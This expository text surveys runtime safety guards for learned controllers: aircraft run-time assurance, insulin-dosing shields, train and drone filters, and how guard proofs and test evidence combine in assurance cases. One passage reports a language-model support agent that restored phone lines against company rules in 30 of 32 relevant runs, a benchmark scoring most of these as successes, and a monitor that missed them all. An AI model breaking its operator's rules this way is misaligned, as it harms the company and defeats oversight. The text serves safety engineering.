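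Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A model that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something stops it, so their shield gives the model a list of safe actions at every step. Because they calculate the shield in advance, from a safety specification and a simplified description of how the environment behaves, it works from the start of training.

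Later shields can also account for chance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates the risk of each action in each state and removes actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. One test used thresholds of 1% and 0.1% for a simulated agent crossing slippery ground next to lava. With any threshold above zero, the shield still permits some actions that could end in the lava.

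In aviation, the standards body ASTM International turned the design into a standard practice, F3269. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the titles of both editions, which show that the standard's scope grew. The 2017 edition covers ways to "safely bound flight behavior" of unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The 2021 edition covers aircraft systems in general and names run-time assurance, the aviation term for this kind of guard, as the method. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says the approach is for functions too complex to approve at the level their role demands. A highly assured monitor with trusted inputs watches the complex function.

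Current research applies the same design to larger systems. *GURU* puts a rules engine between several learned agents and a set of validated algorithms, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the design to perception rather than control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats a guard as a complement to testing and verification, on the grounds that none of the three is enough alone.

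### What experiments have found

Singletary and colleagues tested a guard on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. It supervised a human pilot, whom the team instructed to break its limits. Instead of switching abruptly, the guard blended two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command.

Well inside the recoverable set, λ was close to 0 and the pilot flew the aircraft. At the boundary, λ reached 1 and the fallback, a level 180-degree turn, had full control. The limits included minimum and maximum altitudes, a virtual fence and a maximum load of 4 g.

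The team reports success in all 14 test scenarios, flown over five flights. The aircraft never crossed the fence or left its permitted altitudes. The measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, although the guard never commanded more than 4 g. The real control system overshot the commands because it was more complicated than the guard's model of it. Engineers could prevent this with a safety margin, but that would reduce the aircraft's permitted performance.

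Another drawback was that the guard began to intervene relatively far above the minimum altitude. When the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and fallback. A more forceful guard would have reduced this motion, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The tests are good evidence that this kind of guard can work on a real aircraft against a determined operator, but they don't show how often an AI pilot would need it.

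Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the same learned insulin-dosing controllers with and without a guard on simulated patients. They used eight training methods meant to keep a controller within safety limits, and trained each controller on a single patient. For seven of the eight methods, the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower when the controllers treated new patients for seven days than when they treated the training patient.

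The guard predicts how a patient's glucose will develop after each of the controller's preferred doses. If the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the guard makes the controller less likely to choose that dose. If glucose is already below 60, it blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates. For two of the better methods and the worst one, glucose was outside the target range for the following share of the time, without and with the guard:

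| Training method | Type 1 diabetes | Type 2, with a pump | Type 2, without a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 19.2%, 14.5% | 18.5%, 5.0% | 25.2%, 20.0% |
| PPO-Lag | 22.5%, 14.4% | 21.2%, 7.1% | 22.7%, 18.3% |
| PCPO | 64.7%, 64.9% | 58.4%, 56.4% | 57.9%, 55.0% |

The guard clearly helped the better controllers but could not fix the worst one, because it mostly selects among doses the controller already favours. In the group without pumps, it also made glucose levels more variable for three of the eight methods.

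This guard does not provide a guarantee by construction. Kwon and colleagues prove that a dose that passes the check will probably keep glucose above 70 mg/dL if the forecast is rarely more than 10 mg/dL too high. But the forecasts come from another trained network. The guard only discourages bad doses, so the controller can still choose one. The guard also stops checking forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL because it tends to overreact in that range.

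The researchers also tried a guard with fixed thresholds, which engineers could verify much more easily. It often made results worse for these patients than having no guard. It corrected high glucose with too much insulin, then recommended food to correct the resulting low, so glucose swung between high and low.

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes another dosing controller with a safety filter. Its simulated patients had 60% less hypoglycemia than those treated by two other controllers, but they still spent 8.83% of their time below 70 mg/dL, or about two hours a day. Because the other controllers differed in more than the filter, the comparison does not show how much the filter contributed.

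*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) simulated a train that uses AI to recognise signals, with 500 runs for each combination of two guards. One guard ignored any signal detected where the map showed none, and the other was a separate program that checked each detection. With neither guard, the train always stopped for a signal that did not exist and never reached a real one. Both guards prevented such false stops, but the two together did worse than the map check alone.

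Neither guard could help when the AI missed a real signal, so the train could still run past it, and the likelihood of dangerous situations remained high. Without guards, false stops had kept the train from ever getting far enough to miss a signal. Removing those stops made the train more useful but also exposed it to this hazard.

### Whether the model can carry a lower integrity level

If engineers develop a guard and its fallback to aviation's level A, and the two block every dangerous proposal, a fault in the model can only trigger the fallback unnecessarily. The model should then need only the level appropriate to that consequence. The same reasoning allows an interlock to lower the class of medical software. It is attractive in aviation because EASA will not at first accept trained components at levels A and B. The argument holds only if the guard is independent of the model and receives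 correct sensor data, the fallback is adequate, and the list of hazards is complete.

It is hard to make a guard independent of the model if both rely on the same software. For example, one program might clean up the camera images for both, and an error there could mislead both. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* points out that treating this program as part of the model defeats the purpose of having a guard, because either the guard depends on something less trustworthy than itself or the developers have to raise the model to the guard's level. They can avoid both problems by making the shared program a separate component at level A.

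Running a second copy of the model as the guard would not help, because both copies would make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor instead. A braking formula is already very different from a neural network, but both may be built to the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add this kind of doubt to their estimate for a possibly perfect channel.

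Guards often fail the sensing premise. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car whose emergency brake acts only when a neural network detects an obstacle nearby. If the network misses a pedestrian, the brake does not act. A separate radar would help. Engineers could also reverse the rule, so that the guard treats the way ahead as blocked unless an independent system confirms it is clear. A missed detection would then cause a blocking error, and the vehicle would wait. Railway signalling already does this for other trains, but the equipment that detects trains will not usually detect a fallen tree.

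If engineers know how inaccurate a sensor can be, they can add a margin for the error. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), small drones have to stay 100 metres apart and learn each other's positions from radio broadcasts. If poor satellite reception could put each position off by up to 15 metres, the reported distance would have to be at least 130 metres. This margin works only as long as each error stays within 15 metres.

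The fallback must also work in every state where the guard might use it. The drones follow fixed routes and can only speed up, slow down or hold their speed, so a drone caught between two others may have no safe option left. The guard must prevent such situations, which requires a correct recoverable set. For the train, engineers can calculate this set using the worst braking they expect, or measure the condition of the rails and adjust the limit.

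An adequate fallback can still do harm if it acts too often. Full braking may injure standing passengers on a train, and an aircraft has no state as safe as a stopped train. If the model's bad proposals trigger full braking once a day, the model contributes to any resulting injuries, and its integrity level has to reflect that even if the guard is perfect.

The last premise, that the list of hazards is complete, fails most easily. A guard that prevents collisions does not stop a train from taking a curve too fast. Engineers can add more rules, and Singletary and colleagues combined several by always using the one closest to being violated. But the fallback then has to satisfy all the rules at once, so each new rule can shrink the recoverable set. For example, a pilot who has to pull up hard to avoid the ground may be unable to do so within the aircraft's load limit.

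A guard also cannot easily catch wrong decisions that its rules permit. For example, a guard that limits an infusion pump to 8 mL/h allows 5 mL/h for a patient who needs 2 mL/h. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in guards for self-driving cars, which mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions. A car might pass every such check and still choose a route that prevents it from completing its journey.

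A separate limit for each patient could catch more errors, but a guard that could recognise every wrong dose would itself be a dosing algorithm, and the model would hardly be necessary. For errors within the limit, the model therefore needs an integrity level that matches the harm a wrong dose could cause.

The argument is sound for each hazard that meets its premises, but one guard rarely justifies a lower level for the model as a whole. Engineers have to assess each hazard separately, and the model must meet the highest level that any of them still requires. That level might be low for the train's model if the guard covers every dangerous speed and has its own sensors, but it would probably remain high for the pump's model.

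### Combining the guard with tests of the model

An assurance case usually needs both a proof about the guard and test results for the model, and it is easy to count the same protection twice. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) shows how to keep the two kinds of evidence separate. Huang examined 456 recorded runs in which a language model handled customer support for a telephone company. One of the company's 20 rules forbids the model to restore a phone line after reading that the contract has ended. This situation arose in 32 runs, and the model broke the rule in 30 of them. The benchmark counted 22 of these runs as successes because its scoring did not check this rule.

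Huang then replayed the recorded actions through a gate, a guard that blocks forbidden actions, and the gate blocked all 30 restorations. The guarantee covers every future run of a system with this gate, provided that every restoration passes through it and the record it checks is the one in force when the action takes place. The gate cannot verify that the record is true. Like an interlock, it also cannot enforce rules that require an action, such as running a diagnostic after every repair.

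Huang records separately that the system without the gate broke the rule 30 times and that the system with the gate cannot break it under the stated assumptions. He does not transfer test results for the other 19 rules from one system to the other. After a refusal, the model would have continued differently, perhaps by trying another way to restore the line or by telling the customer something false. The replay ended at the refusal, so it provides no evidence of what the model would have done next.

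Huang also warns against counting related evidence as independent. He trained a monitor to predict which runs the benchmark would mark as failures, and it flagged 161 of the 231. If the monitor and the benchmark had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 93. But the monitor had learned from the benchmark's labels, so Huang calls them "one witness, not two". The monitor detected none of the 30 forbidden restorations.

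The same method works for the train. Suppose it runs for 10,000 hours with its guard and never collides with anything. This result already includes the guard's protection. An engineer who treats it as the model's own safety record, and then claims that the guard makes collisions rarer still, has counted the guard twice. It is better to list each claim with the system that its evidence applies to:

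| Claim | Evidence | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| The train can always stop before a detected obstacle | Proof about the guard, under stated assumptions | Any model with this guard and these brakes |
| The sensors rarely miss an obstacle | Tests with obstacles in known positions | These sensors |
| The rails rarely allow less braking than 0.8 m/s² | Brake measurements | This line, in the weather measured |
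| Other dangerous failures are rare | Tests with the guard switched on | This model with this guard |

Huang shows that engineers can add the upper limits on the rates of different kinds of failure without assuming that the failures are independent. A failure ruled out by proof adds nothing to the total as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Suppose collisions from missed obstacles occur at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour, collisions from poor rails at most 10⁻⁶ times, and other dangerous failures at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ times. The total is then at most 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the total holds with at least 85% confidence, because the 5% doubts about the three limits add up to 15%.

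This sum does not include the model's error rate without the guard. Engineers can still use that rate to estimate roughly how often the guard will have to brake, and so how often passengers might fall.

The table also shows which evidence remains valid when the model changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that suppliers may update AI models outside their users' control. The proof about the guard would still hold after such an update. So would the evidence about the sensors and the rails, if the model plays no part in detecting obstacles. But the operator would have to repeat the tests of the model and guard together, and would know to do so only if the supplier disclosed the update or the operator detected it another way.
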